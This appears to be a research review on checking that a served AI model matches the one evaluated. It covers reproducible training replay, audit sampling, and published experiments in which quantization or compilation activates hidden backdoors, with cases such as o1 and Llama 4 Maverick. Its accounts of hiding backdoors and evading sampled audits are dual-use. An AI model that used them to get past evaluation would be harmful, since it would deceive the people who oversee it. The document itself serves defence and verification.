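A rebuild can expose tampering on a build server, which neither source review nor a signature can do. *Reproducible Builds* (2024), a blog post, therefore goes too far in arguing that reproducible builds have no effect on supply-chain security. That criticism is much fairer for attacks like XZ, in which the inputs were already bad. The post is also right that reproducible builds take a lot of time, energy and resources. The NixOS study alone took 14,296 hours of building, and Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs that Debian's volunteers have had fixed.

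Rebuilding can also miss compromised tools. Debian's rebuilders use the same earlier packages as the original build, so even if every package matched, someone would still have to audit those tools, as Josefsson notes in *Building Debian in a GitLab Pipeline*. Malka and colleagues likewise downloaded each package's build environment from NixOS's official store. A compiler corrupted like Thompson's would have put the same Trojan into both the original and the rebuilt copy, which is why diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler.

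A match therefore shows that the same recorded inputs and tools gave the same output on every machine that tried, but not that the inputs were good. If an AI developer repeated a quantization and got a file identical to the one being served, it would know that the served file came from the weights it had fed into the converter. It would still have to compare the hash of those weights with the one the evaluators recorded to know that they were the weights tested.

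## Experiments in re-running AI training and inference

Like a software build, training turns recorded inputs into a file. If repeating a training run gave the same weights bit for bit, an auditor could check a model much as Debian's rebuilders check packages. But with ordinary training software, two runs on the same data and code often produce different weights, even without tampering. Researchers have removed the technical causes of these differences for fairly small models. The expense of a second run is harder to reduce, so most proposals repeat only part of the training.

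### Why two honest runs give different weights

Computers store the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and the same happens when it adds the last number. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but training involves a vast number of sums and each step starts from the results of the one before, so small differences can build up.

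Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split a long sum into parts, add up the parts at the same time and then combine the results. Different types of GPU split the sum differently. For *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software, data order and random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices). Runs on the same type of GPU produced identical weights, while the weights from runs on different types differed more as training went on.

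*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism as exact repetition on one machine, and reproducibility as exact agreement between different kinds of hardware. It lists several obstacles to reproducibility besides the order of addition. Chips can round once or twice when calculating a × b + c. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Different kinds of chip also generate different random numbers from the same seed. Changing the number of GPUs in a cluster usually changes which training examples the model processes together.

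As with timestamps and file order in software builds, the remedy is to hold constant whatever would otherwise vary. But innocent differences do more harm in training. A timestamp changes a few bytes of a binary, which a tool can locate, while a rounding difference early in a training run can spread to nearly every weight. An auditor can therefore learn very little about where the runs diverged by comparing the final files.

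### The cost of a second run

Repeating a software build usually takes little computing. The builds in the NixOS study described earlier took a little over a minute each on average. Large training runs take far more. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) cites 16,384 GPUs for Meta's Llama 3 405B and 32,000 for its Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights, and notes that a complete run can occupy a cluster for months. One month on 32,000 GPUs comes to 23 million GPU-hours. Repeating such a run in full would roughly double the computing bill, and an outside auditor would need a cluster of similar size.

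Replaying training can take much less computation if the developer saves checkpoints. The checker loads one checkpoint, re-runs the training up to the next and compares the results, without redoing anything earlier. For this to work, a checkpoint has to hold more than the weights. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, because leaving any of these out can change the training that follows.

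### Making every bit match

Srivastava and colleagues were among the first to replay training exactly across different types of GPU. In their method, the trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's results to 32 bits, which removes most of the small discrepancies between GPUs. Occasionally, two GPUs get values on either side of a rounding boundary, and one rounds up while the other rounds down. The trainer therefore logs the direction of every rounding close enough to the boundary to matter, and the auditor uses the logged direction wherever its own rounding differs.

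This produced identical weights for ResNet-50, an image classifier, and for a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an early language model. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 roundings per training step, but the logs took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50. A dishonest trainer could also choose which way to round in the close cases. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these choices are too few to plant a particular backdoor, though they leave a full analysis to future work.

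*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) needs no log because its software library, RepOps, makes every chip add numbers in the same order, though this slows the computation. *Verde* also reduces the work of settling a dispute. A client gives the same training job to two companies, and if the final hashes differ, a referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step on which they disagree. The referee then compares hashes within that step to find the first operation that differs, such as one matrix multiplication, and re-runs only that operation.

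The client gets the correct result as long as one of the companies is honest, but has to pay for the training twice. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof of correct training would instead cost at least 10,000 times as much as the training itself. At that stage, RepOps worked only for runs on a single GPU.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn extended RepOps to a cluster of 48 GPUs and used it to train a language model, OPEN-1B, from scratch. Gensyn, which also took part in Verde, wants to train models on a network of untrusted GPUs. The team fixed the order in which the machines combine their results, and put the training data in a single sequence that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. They published the data, a hash for each of the run's 80,957 steps and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can re-run a step on one ordinary computer, including a recent Mac, and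 compare its hash with the published one.

At the speed they report for eight GPUs, one GPU of the same type would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and nearly two and a half years for the whole run. They therefore propose that many independent auditors each certify some of the steps. Somebody would have to assign the steps, because auditors who picked them at random would need about 960,000 audits on average to cover every step at least once.

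Donaghy and colleagues write that their method can detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data and guarantees that the model was trained exactly as declared. Both claims hold if auditors have covered every step. The method would not expose a backdoor in the disclosed data, 332 million documents that come mostly from the web and are too many for anyone to read.

Auditors also have to trust RepOps, Gensyn's library, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. An auditor who uses it to check Gensyn's model could inherit a bug or a backdoor, as Thompson's users did when they rebuilt a compiler with the corrupted one. But exact replay also allows a better check, close to diverse double-compiling. If Gensyn published the rules that RepOps follows, another team could write its own version, and the two should produce the same weights bit for bit.

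Xia and colleagues avoid the problem of differing hardware by requiring the auditor to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights and replayed 2,100 steps, all of which matched exactly. They used LoRA, so the steps changed only a small set of weights added to each model.

They also tested a complete audit on a 100-step run with three planted faults: a false report of the model's error at step 19, a false report of the size of an update at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor picked ten steps at random, accepted the first seven, rejected step 35 and stopped. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults. The random audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training itself. It was slow because checking one step means replaying everything since the last checkpoint, so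 the auditor had to run 34 steps to check eight.

### Accepting small differences

Exact replay restricts the trainer's choice of software and often of hardware. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor use a different type of GPU from the trainer's and accepts small differences in the results. It compares gradients, the numbers that tell the training algorithm how to adjust each weight. Before the job starts, the client or a third party runs the first part of it on several types of GPU and measures how much gradients from honest training differ. The auditor later replays random stretches of the real run and rejects any whose gradients differ from the replayed ones by much more than that.

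Su and colleagues calibrated the limits on ten types of GPU from Nvidia and AMD, and tried the method on language models, an image classifier and an image generator. All of their attacks failed, including one that kept its changes within the limits. In the main tests, the method rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps.

A replay that tolerates differences is still weaker evidence than an exact match. Su and colleagues claim to catch only tampering that shows up in the gradients, and they set their limits by measurement, so a cleverer attack might stay within them. Proof-of-learning, a 2021 method that also compared replayed weights within a tolerance, had this weakness. Other researchers later showed how to forge records that passed its check using less computation than honest training.

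In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested whether a checker could judge a training run from its statistics alone, such as gradient size. The checker trains a separate copy of the model from a different random starting point. The two sets of weights will never match, but the statistics should look similar if both runs are honest. This comparison exposed strong tampering that affected every step, but no statistical test they tried could tell honest runs from fabricated ones that reused genuine statistics. Replaying random segments exposed the fabrications, which suggests that a plausible training log is poor evidence unless somebody repeats some of the computation.

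| Experiment | Largest model | Agreement required | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights, fine-tuning | Exact, across three types of GPU | Training takes 1.2–1.4 times as long, auditing 1.3–1.7 times |
| Arun and colleagues | 8 billion weights, LoRA fine-tuning | Exact, one GPU per run | 126% more time for fine-tuning; 67% for training a 1-billion-weight model on a large GPU |
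| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion weights, pre-training | Exact, across GPUs and ordinary processors | Training takes about 5 times as long |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion weights, LoRA fine-tuning | Exact, on matching hardware | 13.4–49.9% more training time at 7 billion weights |
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion weights, fine-tuning | Within measured limits | 14.3% more computation, including the audit |
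| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 weights, full training | Within a tolerance | Checking costs 1.5–2.3 times as much as retraining |

### How far this is from a frontier model

OPEN-1B is the only language model in the table that researchers pre-trained from scratch, and it has about a thousandth as many weights as Behemoth. Its training took about 32,000 GPU-hours, or one hour on a cluster of 32,000 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues had the resources to train it on only a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B. It averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo.

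The fivefold figure also understates RepOps's slowdown, because Donaghy and colleagues ran it with 8-bit arithmetic and compared it with ordinary software using 16-bit arithmetic. When both used 16 bits, on eight GPUs, RepOps was 12 times slower. Better engineering should reduce the slowdown. Hashing the model's state alone took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step, and the researchers expect to eliminate nearly all of that. But no frontier developer is likely to accept a slowdown close to this size for a whole run.

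All of these experiments used a fixed set of training data. In reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily in post-training, the model generates some of the text it learns from, so an exact replay would have to reproduce that text too.

Exact repetition on the same kind of hardware looks more practical at scale. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses to find bugs in training jobs of up to 512 AI chips by comparing two runs bit for bit. They note that Google designed the training system for PaLM, its 2022 large language model, to give identical results when resumed from any checkpoint. This required tight control over all the hardware and software, which they consider rare elsewhere and easily broken by a single library update.

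ByteDance's experience also shows that a mismatch can have many innocent causes. In one run on about a thousand GPUs, a bug in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, occasionally corrupted a few numbers on one GPU, and engineers searched for the cause for five days without finding it. The tool also identified 21 machines that were producing wrong results without any error message, though all had passed their makers' health checks. One such machine could cause an honest developer to fail an exact replay, and frequent innocent mismatches could hide tampering, as they can in software builds.

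### How much would a random sample catch?

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 segments and publishes the hash of the checkpoint at the end of each. A checker then picks 50 segments at random and replays them exactly. The checker has a 5% chance of picking an altered segment if an attacker altered one, and about a 65% chance of picking at least one if the attacker altered twenty. To have a 95% chance of catching the attack, the checker would have to replay 950 segments in the first case and about 140 in the second.

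Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of replaying at least one altered segment as 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*, where *s* is the share of segments altered and *k* is the number replayed. With *s* = 0.02 and *k* = 50, the formula gives 64%. The true figure is slightly higher because the checker never picks the same segment twice.

As Xia and colleagues point out, segments after the altered one start from the altered weights and continue correctly from there, so a replay will reproduce them and won't reveal the attack. The developer also has to publish the hashes before the checker picks the segments, or an attacker could prepare clean records for just those 50.

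Sampling works poorly against an attacker who needs only a short stretch of training. In the poisoning experiments cited earlier, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A typical step in OPEN-1B's training processed 1,152 passages of text, so all 250 documents could fit into one step if they were short. A checker who replayed 50 of the 80,957 steps at random would have a 0.06% chance of picking that step. It is unclear whether the documents would work as well if the model saw them all at once.

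Checkers can improve their odds of picking an altered step by concentrating on steps that look unusual. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how much the model's error and weights changed. When the cheater trained some steps at four times the agreed learning rate, the ranking cut the time needed for a 90% chance of picking an altered step by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. When the cheater skipped updates instead, few of the altered steps stood out, and the audit took 38% longer than a purely random one. Xia and colleagues also knew which steps were altered when they chose the sample sizes, which a real auditor would not.

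Suppose the attacker leaves all 1,000 segments unchanged and edits the weights after the last recorded checkpoint. The checker could replay the entire run and find nothing wrong, because the edit isn't in any segment. But comparing the hash of that checkpoint with the hash of the shipped file would reveal the edit. Su and colleagues include this check in their method, confirming that the model the client receives matches the last recorded state. If the attacker had altered segment 400 instead, both files would contain the fault and the hashes would match.

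Replaying training checks how a model was built, while comparing hashes checks whether it is the same model that was tested. A developer worried only about substitution after the evaluation doesn't need to replay training, provided that somebody trustworthy recorded the hash of the tested weights. Hashing is also fast. Arun and colleagues hashed the weights and training state of an 8-billion-weight model in about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip. If the developer quantized the weights after the tests, it would also have to repeat that conversion.

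### Recomputing a model's answers

A hash of the stored file doesn't show which weights a server has loaded, but recomputing some of the server's answers could. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) studied whether the answers can be recomputed exactly. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and had in mind agreements between rival countries to restrain AI development. Each country would need to check what the other's computers were doing.

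Cankaya ran models on two widely used serving programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifying either. The results were identical to the last bit whenever the GPU type, software versions, quantization format, division of the model between GPUs and batch size were the same. Under those conditions, the small variations that many people regard as unavoidable noise did not appear. Batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, can affect the rounding in each answer's calculations, but the contents of the other requests made no difference.

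The exceptions were some models quantized to integers, for which one program added partial results in whatever order they arrived. The same model gave repeatable results with another program.

Only the batch size, among the conditions Cankaya lists, changes from moment to moment, so the host would need to record only one extra number per pass through the model. Cankaya contrasts this with earlier software from Thinking Machines Lab, which made results independent of batch size but meant a server could handle about 20% fewer requests. The checker also doesn't need the same GPU, because Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. Cankaya validated the program on a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights.

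Comparing exact numbers is a much more sensitive test than comparing answers. In the two-weight example near the start, a checker who saw only the "yes" and "no" answers would usually have missed the altered weight, but comparing the sums behind those answers would have revealed it. A swapped language model would also usually produce different probabilities, even when it wrote the same words. The comparison could still miss a change that disappeared in rounding or affected a part of the model the request didn't use.

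The checker needs a copy of the tested weights, so customers without one can only run statistical tests on a service's answers. The host must not know in advance which answers the checker will recompute, or it could use the tested model just for those. The checker should also get the answers from users or from the network, because a dishonest host could log the tested model's answers while sending users another model's.

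## Experiments on models that change when compiled or compressed

Comparing hashes is simple if the served file should be identical to the tested one, but developers often change the file between testing and serving, for example by quantizing the model or compiling it. A deep-learning compiler turns the model's calculations into machine code for a particular chip. Quantization and compilation are legitimate, but either can change how the model behaves, and researchers have shown with small models that an attacker can exploit this.

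### How rounding makes two models one

Suppose a quantizer rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.75 then becomes 0.5, including 0.31 and 0.44. Now take a model that multiplies its input by a single weight and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.4. Given the input 1, it answers "no" if the weight is 0.31 and "yes" if the weight is 0.44. After rounding, both versions have the weight 0.5 and answer "yes". Someone who tested the 0.31 version only before rounding would record "no", although users of the rounded model would get "yes".

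Real quantizers use finer grids, but *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can still behave well before quantization and harmfully after it. Many full-precision models round to the same quantized model, and they can behave differently from one another. If the quantized model is harmful, an attacker can look for a well-behaved full-precision model that rounds to it.

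Quantization without tampering also changes some answers. Rane (2026) measured this in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, using four common conversion tools on four image classifiers and a model that judges the sentiment of sentences. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit numbers reproduced every decision of the original model. Four of the 14 main 8-bit conversions of the image models left accuracy nearly unchanged but altered 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions. One of these four corrected 102 of the original model's mistakes and added 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points.

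Most of the decisions that changed had been close. For one photograph, the original model gave golden retriever a 14% probability and cocker spaniel 12%. Many quantizers use a small sample of data to decide how to round, and when Rane changed that sample, the two versions of one model disagreed on 3.4% of images. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence of tampering.

### Models that misbehave only after quantization

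Image classifiers were the first models in which researchers planted backdoors that quantization activates. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated one of these early experiments, and the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time once the weights were rounded to 8 bits. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes such backdoors as a supply-chain threat, because the released model looks harmless until someone downstream compresses it.

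Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. They modified several small models to write secure code at full precision and insecure code after quantization, then tested them on tasks prone to four kinds of security flaw. At full precision, 82.6% of the modified StarCoder-3b's answers were free of these flaws, compared with 70.5% for the original model. After 8-bit quantization, only 2.8% were. The quantized model scored 19.8 on a standard coding benchmark, close to the original's 20.2, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

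The attack has since become more effective. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model trained to refuse harmful requests. At full precision, the altered model complied with 2.5% of such requests, slightly fewer than the original did. After 4-bit quantization, it complied with 96%. The researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so some of those answers may have been useless.

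The 2024 method had already reached 89% on the same test. The improvement was larger for inserting advertising, where the highest rate rose from 25% to 76%.

Dardini and colleagues applied the attack to translation models with about 1.2 billion weights. At full precision the models never swapped the terms for friendly and hostile forces in military messages, but after quantization they swapped up to 85% of them. The attack depended on knowing which quantizer the victim would use, which an insider would know but an outsider would have to guess. One model, prepared for an 8-bit method, swapped 86% of the terms under that method and only 5% under a common 4-bit one, although another model still swapped 46%. Dardini and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the preparation noticeably lowered the models' translation scores even before quantization.

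### Backdoors that appear during compilation

A deep-learning compiler turns a model written in a general-purpose framework such as PyTorch into a program tuned to one kind of chip. It represents the model as a graph of operations, merges and simplifies the operations where it can, then generates machine code. For example, it might replace (0.1*x* + 0.3 − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1*x* + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but rounding can make their results differ slightly.

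In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues altered the widely used compiler TVM so that it added a hidden detector to the models it compiled. When the detector found a secret pattern in the input, such as a particular spacing between successive uses of the word "and", the model gave the attacker's chosen output. The backdoor worked every time and did not affect accuracy on ordinary inputs. It did not change the weights, so examining them could not have revealed it.

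*ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post by the same team on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, links the experiment to Thompson's lecture. Thompson's compiler recognized the source code of a login program, while the Cambridge compiler recognizes whether a model processes images or text. The Cambridge compiler did not copy itself into later compilers, so someone could have found the added code, but only by reading the compiler's source line by line.

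Testing the compiled model would almost certainly have missed the backdoor. The team estimated that even someone who knew the general scheme would have to search nearly 5 million possible spacings of "and". The chosen spacing does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The machine code did contain clues. The compiler had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, and the names of the added functions suggested their purpose. As with the corrupted compiler at Bell Labs, a more careful attacker could have hidden the names.

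An attacker may be able to activate a backdoor using an honest compiler. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) prepared models with backdoors that were switched on by the tiny rounding differences compilation causes. They tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance, and the models scored about as clean as untouched ones on four backdoor detectors. After compilation, the trigger worked 96.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the setting.

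In a further experiment, the backdoor targeted one combination of compiler and chip. It worked 99.8% of the time on that combination and at chance level on the other five. Evaluators who knew the trigger could still miss such a backdoor if they tested the model on different hardware from the servers that run it.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and reported "natural triggers", which nobody had planted, in 31 of them. The researchers searched for images on which a model's top two answers were almost tied, so that a rounding difference could change the result, and then kept the pixels that mattered most. The triggers they found were fairly large. Rane's strict 32-bit conversions changed no decisions on thousands of ordinary images, which suggests that such ties rarely matter unless someone looks for them.

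### How close are these attacks to a swap inside a developer?

Most of these experiments assume a malicious publisher who uploads a model for others to download. The victim tests it at full precision, finds nothing wrong and then converts it. This is a realistic danger for people who run open models, but a company that serves its own model does the training and conversion itself. An employee could prepare the weights in the same way, but only before the evaluation. The company would then be serving a faithful conversion of the weights it tested, without any swap.

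*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) separates attacks that prepare the weights from attacks on the quantization process, such as changing the direction in which a tool rounds. Corrupting a conversion tool is closer to swapping a model after its safety tests, because the tested weights are clean and the fault enters afterwards. The Cambridge compiler is one such tool. Like SUNSPOT at SolarWinds, it leaves the reviewed input intact and alters the build's output.

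The models were also small. The largest in the 2024 study had 7 billion weights, and Egashira and colleagues lacked the computing power to try models with 70 billion. These experiments show that conversion can turn a model that passes its tests into a harmful one. They don't show how difficult this would be with a frontier model or whether anyone has done it outside a laboratory.

### Testing what users will get

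Quantizing a model changes practically every byte of its file, so even an honest conversion fails a hash comparison with the tested weights. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a signature on the converted file proves who produced the file but not that it was faithfully converted from the original weights.

The simplest remedy is to convert the model first, then test the converted file and record its hash. The served file should then match the tested one exactly, so an ordinary hash comparison works again. Dardini and colleagues write that testing the exact quantized files would have exposed the bad behavior in all their experiments. This is because their models misbehaved on ordinary requests. Tests could still miss a backdoor with a secret trigger, like the ones in the compiler experiments.

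Testing every converted version can also be a lot of work. One publisher offers 23 quantized versions of a single small model. Rane suggests a quick check that compares the original and converted models' decisions on the 200 inputs that were hardest for the original model to decide, chosen before any conversion. This check flagged all 46 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, and none that changed no decisions. It is a good way to find conversions that went wrong by accident, but weak protection against a careful attacker. Compiling the backdoored models of Chen and colleagues changed fewer than 0.1% of their decisions on ordinary inputs.

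### Repeating the conversion

The other remedy is to make the conversion deterministic and have someone else repeat it from the tested weights. Liu and Tsai studied how often outsiders could do this for GGUF files, a format that many people use to run models on their own computers. They examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories, and none included everything needed to rebuild its file. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but neither the files nor their descriptions fully recorded the software environment used for the conversion.

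They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the better-documented repositories. Using only the publisher's descriptions, they reproduced one. After working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven bit for bit on an Intel-type processor and five on an ARM one. The settings were the precision given to each part of the model and whether the quantizing program rounds once or twice when it calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. This difference in rounding also makes training hard to reproduce. In a separate test of four formats, changing one compiler option made the two types of processor produce identical files, with no measurable loss of quality. The eighth file came from an older version of the software that adapts itself to the processor it runs on, and they never found the right combination.

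Liu and Tsai recalculated one model's calibration statistics from the same text the publisher had used, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. Quantizing the model with the new statistics changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights. Anyone repeating a conversion therefore needs the original statistics file, not just the text used to calculate it.

A developer repeating its own conversion has an easier job, because it can record all of this during the first conversion. Liu and Tsai ran 16 configurations ten times each, and within each configuration the same program on the same machine always produced an identical file. They needed only ordinary processors, so repeating a conversion is far cheaper than repeating training. They did not test quantizers that run on GPUs, whose results may be harder to reproduce exactly.

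Accepting a near match would be a much weaker check than requiring an exact one. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, untampered conversions on different machines varied so much that an attacker could have hidden about two million small, scattered edits among the differences. A few well-chosen edits could have a larger effect. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly changing the stored numbers for a single word, and none of their statistical checks detected the change. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

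Repeating the conversion and testing the converted model catch different faults:

| Where the fault enters | Testing the converted model | Repeating the conversion independently |
|---|---|---|
| Weights prepared to misbehave when quantized | Exposes behavior that appears on ordinary requests | Gives the same bad file, so finds nothing |
| Weights prepared so that an honest compiler activates a trigger | Probably misses the trigger | Gives the same bad program, so finds nothing |
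| Corrupted compiler or quantizer | May miss a secret trigger | Exposes the change if the second copy of the tool is clean |
| Converted file edited afterwards | Depends on the edit | Exposes any edit |

The last two rows matter most to a developer worried about a swap after the evaluation. An independent repeat is the stronger check for both. As with rebuilt software, the second machine has to be out of the attacker's reach and start from the weights the evaluators tested.

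Some defenses against prepared weights make this check harder. Egashira and colleagues added a little random noise to one model's weights before quantizing it, which raised the share of its code that was secure from 18.5% to 97.5% with almost no effect on its benchmark scores. *ReQOR* (2026) repairs the quantized model, using the full-precision one as a reference. Both methods produce a different file from the standard conversion, so a developer using either would have to record the noise or the repair exactly for others to reproduce the result.

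## Cases in which the tested model was not the released one

The conversion backdoors described above existed only in laboratories, but companies have tested one version of an AI system and then given users another. They usually did this by accident or for convenience, and they disclosed most of the differences themselves. The public record does not show, in any of the cases below, that anyone secretly replaced a model's weights after its tests.

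| Case | What differed | How it happened | Different weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | Results on dangerous capabilities came from an earlier checkpoint | Company's choice, disclosed in the system card | Yes |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | A leaderboard score came from a special chat version | Company's choice, disclosed in small print | Yes |
| xAI's Grok, February and May 2025 | The system prompt | Employees changed it without approval | None reported |
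| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Code around the model | Faulty update | None reported |
| Anthropic's Claude, August and September 2025 | Serving software | Three bugs | None reported |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Settings and system prompt | Two product decisions and a bug | None reported |

### o1 and the earlier checkpoint

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in December 2024. In the system card, OpenAI (2024) called the model it tested for dangerous capabilities "near-final" and warned that the production model's results might vary with the final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, evaluated "an earlier checkpoint". Other outside testers used snapshots from various stages of training between October and early December. The US and UK safety institutes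 tested "a version" of o1 that OpenAI didn't identify in the card.

Some results looked odd because o1 did worse than o1-preview, the model it replaced. It solved 13% of college-level hacking challenges, compared with 25% for o1-preview. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) argued that OpenAI had failed to test the model it released. He quoted public replies from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. Roon said that the company had run the system card's evaluations on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Roon wasn't sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better. Asked why the company didn't use the current version and revise the card, roon answered that rapid progress meant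 writing more of these cards. Roon also said the evaluations were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off their abilities.

Mowshowitz rightly thought that this purpose made the mismatch worse. If a company tests a weaker checkpoint than the one it releases, its results will understate what the released model can do, which is more dangerous than overstating it. OpenAI rated o1 medium risk overall and low risk for hacking and acting autonomously. Mowshowitz assumed that the final model belonged in the same categories, but he saw no statement that OpenAI had checked. He asked the company which results applied to the released model but got no substantive reply in the two days before he published.

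His criticism went too far in two places. He complained that OpenAI didn't mention in the card that it was out of date, but the card does say so, although only in a sentence on page 15. He also assumed that METR had tested the final o1, which it had not. OpenAI wrote that it ran evaluations throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch", but did not identify the checkpoint used in that sweep.

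Comparing hashes would have added little here, since OpenAI had already acknowledged that the versions differed. Readers lacked an estimate of how much the versions differed. STREAM, the reporting standard described near the start, later called for developers to provide one.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights. It advertised the model's high rank on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The rank came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta noted in small print, not from the downloadable one. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to human voters, and it changed its policies. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

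The leaderboard measured popularity rather than safety, but the model tested was still not the one released. People noticed quickly because anyone could download the released model and compare its answers with those of the version on the leaderboard. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with o1, because its weights are secret.

### What developers must disclose

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is more explicit than the o1 card about which snapshot produced which scores. Readers still have to trust that the final snapshot is the one on Anthropic's servers.

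Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a report describing the versions they are putting on the market, including how their risks and safeguards differ. They also agree to give outside evaluators access to the most capable released versions as part of monitoring after release, with an exception for models similar to ones already judged safe.

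The second commitment connects the tests more closely to the released model, because the evaluators examine a version already on the market. The first requires a developer to describe its versions, which it could do by listing their names and differences. Neither would expose an insider who altered the weights without the company's knowledge, because the company would report in good faith on a model it was no longer serving.

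### Bugs that degraded a sound model

Between August and early September 2025, Claude gave some users worse answers than it should have. In a postmortem excerpted by Willison (2025), Anthropic blamed three bugs in its infrastructure and denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. InfoQ (2025) summarizes the bugs:

- A routing error sent requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
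- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some of the text that three models produced, for between three days and about a week.
- A hidden bug in XLA, the compiler that prepares models for TPUs, affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The compiler bug affected the top-k step, which narrows the choice of the next word to the most probable candidates. It was an accidental counterpart to the backdoor that Clifford and colleagues built into a compiler. The bug didn't change the weights, so their hash would have matched throughout. Recomputing the model's answers bit for bit would have exposed the bug only if the checker used software without it.

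Anthropic's evaluations had not shown the decline users were reporting. The bugs overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding to its list of affected models on September 12, the day it announced that it had found the causes.

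A second episode involved Claude Code, a programming tool built on Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, so the model thought for less time | March 4 | April 7 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 |
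| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 |

Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. The company had tested two of the changes and misjudged the results. It knew that lower effort made the model slightly less capable but thought the extra speed was worth it. It tested the instruction for several weeks and saw no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

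The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic's employees use Claude Code, but many had a different build from the public one. One internal experiment made the bug hard to reproduce, and a separate change to how the tool displays reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested public builds. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public build and will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

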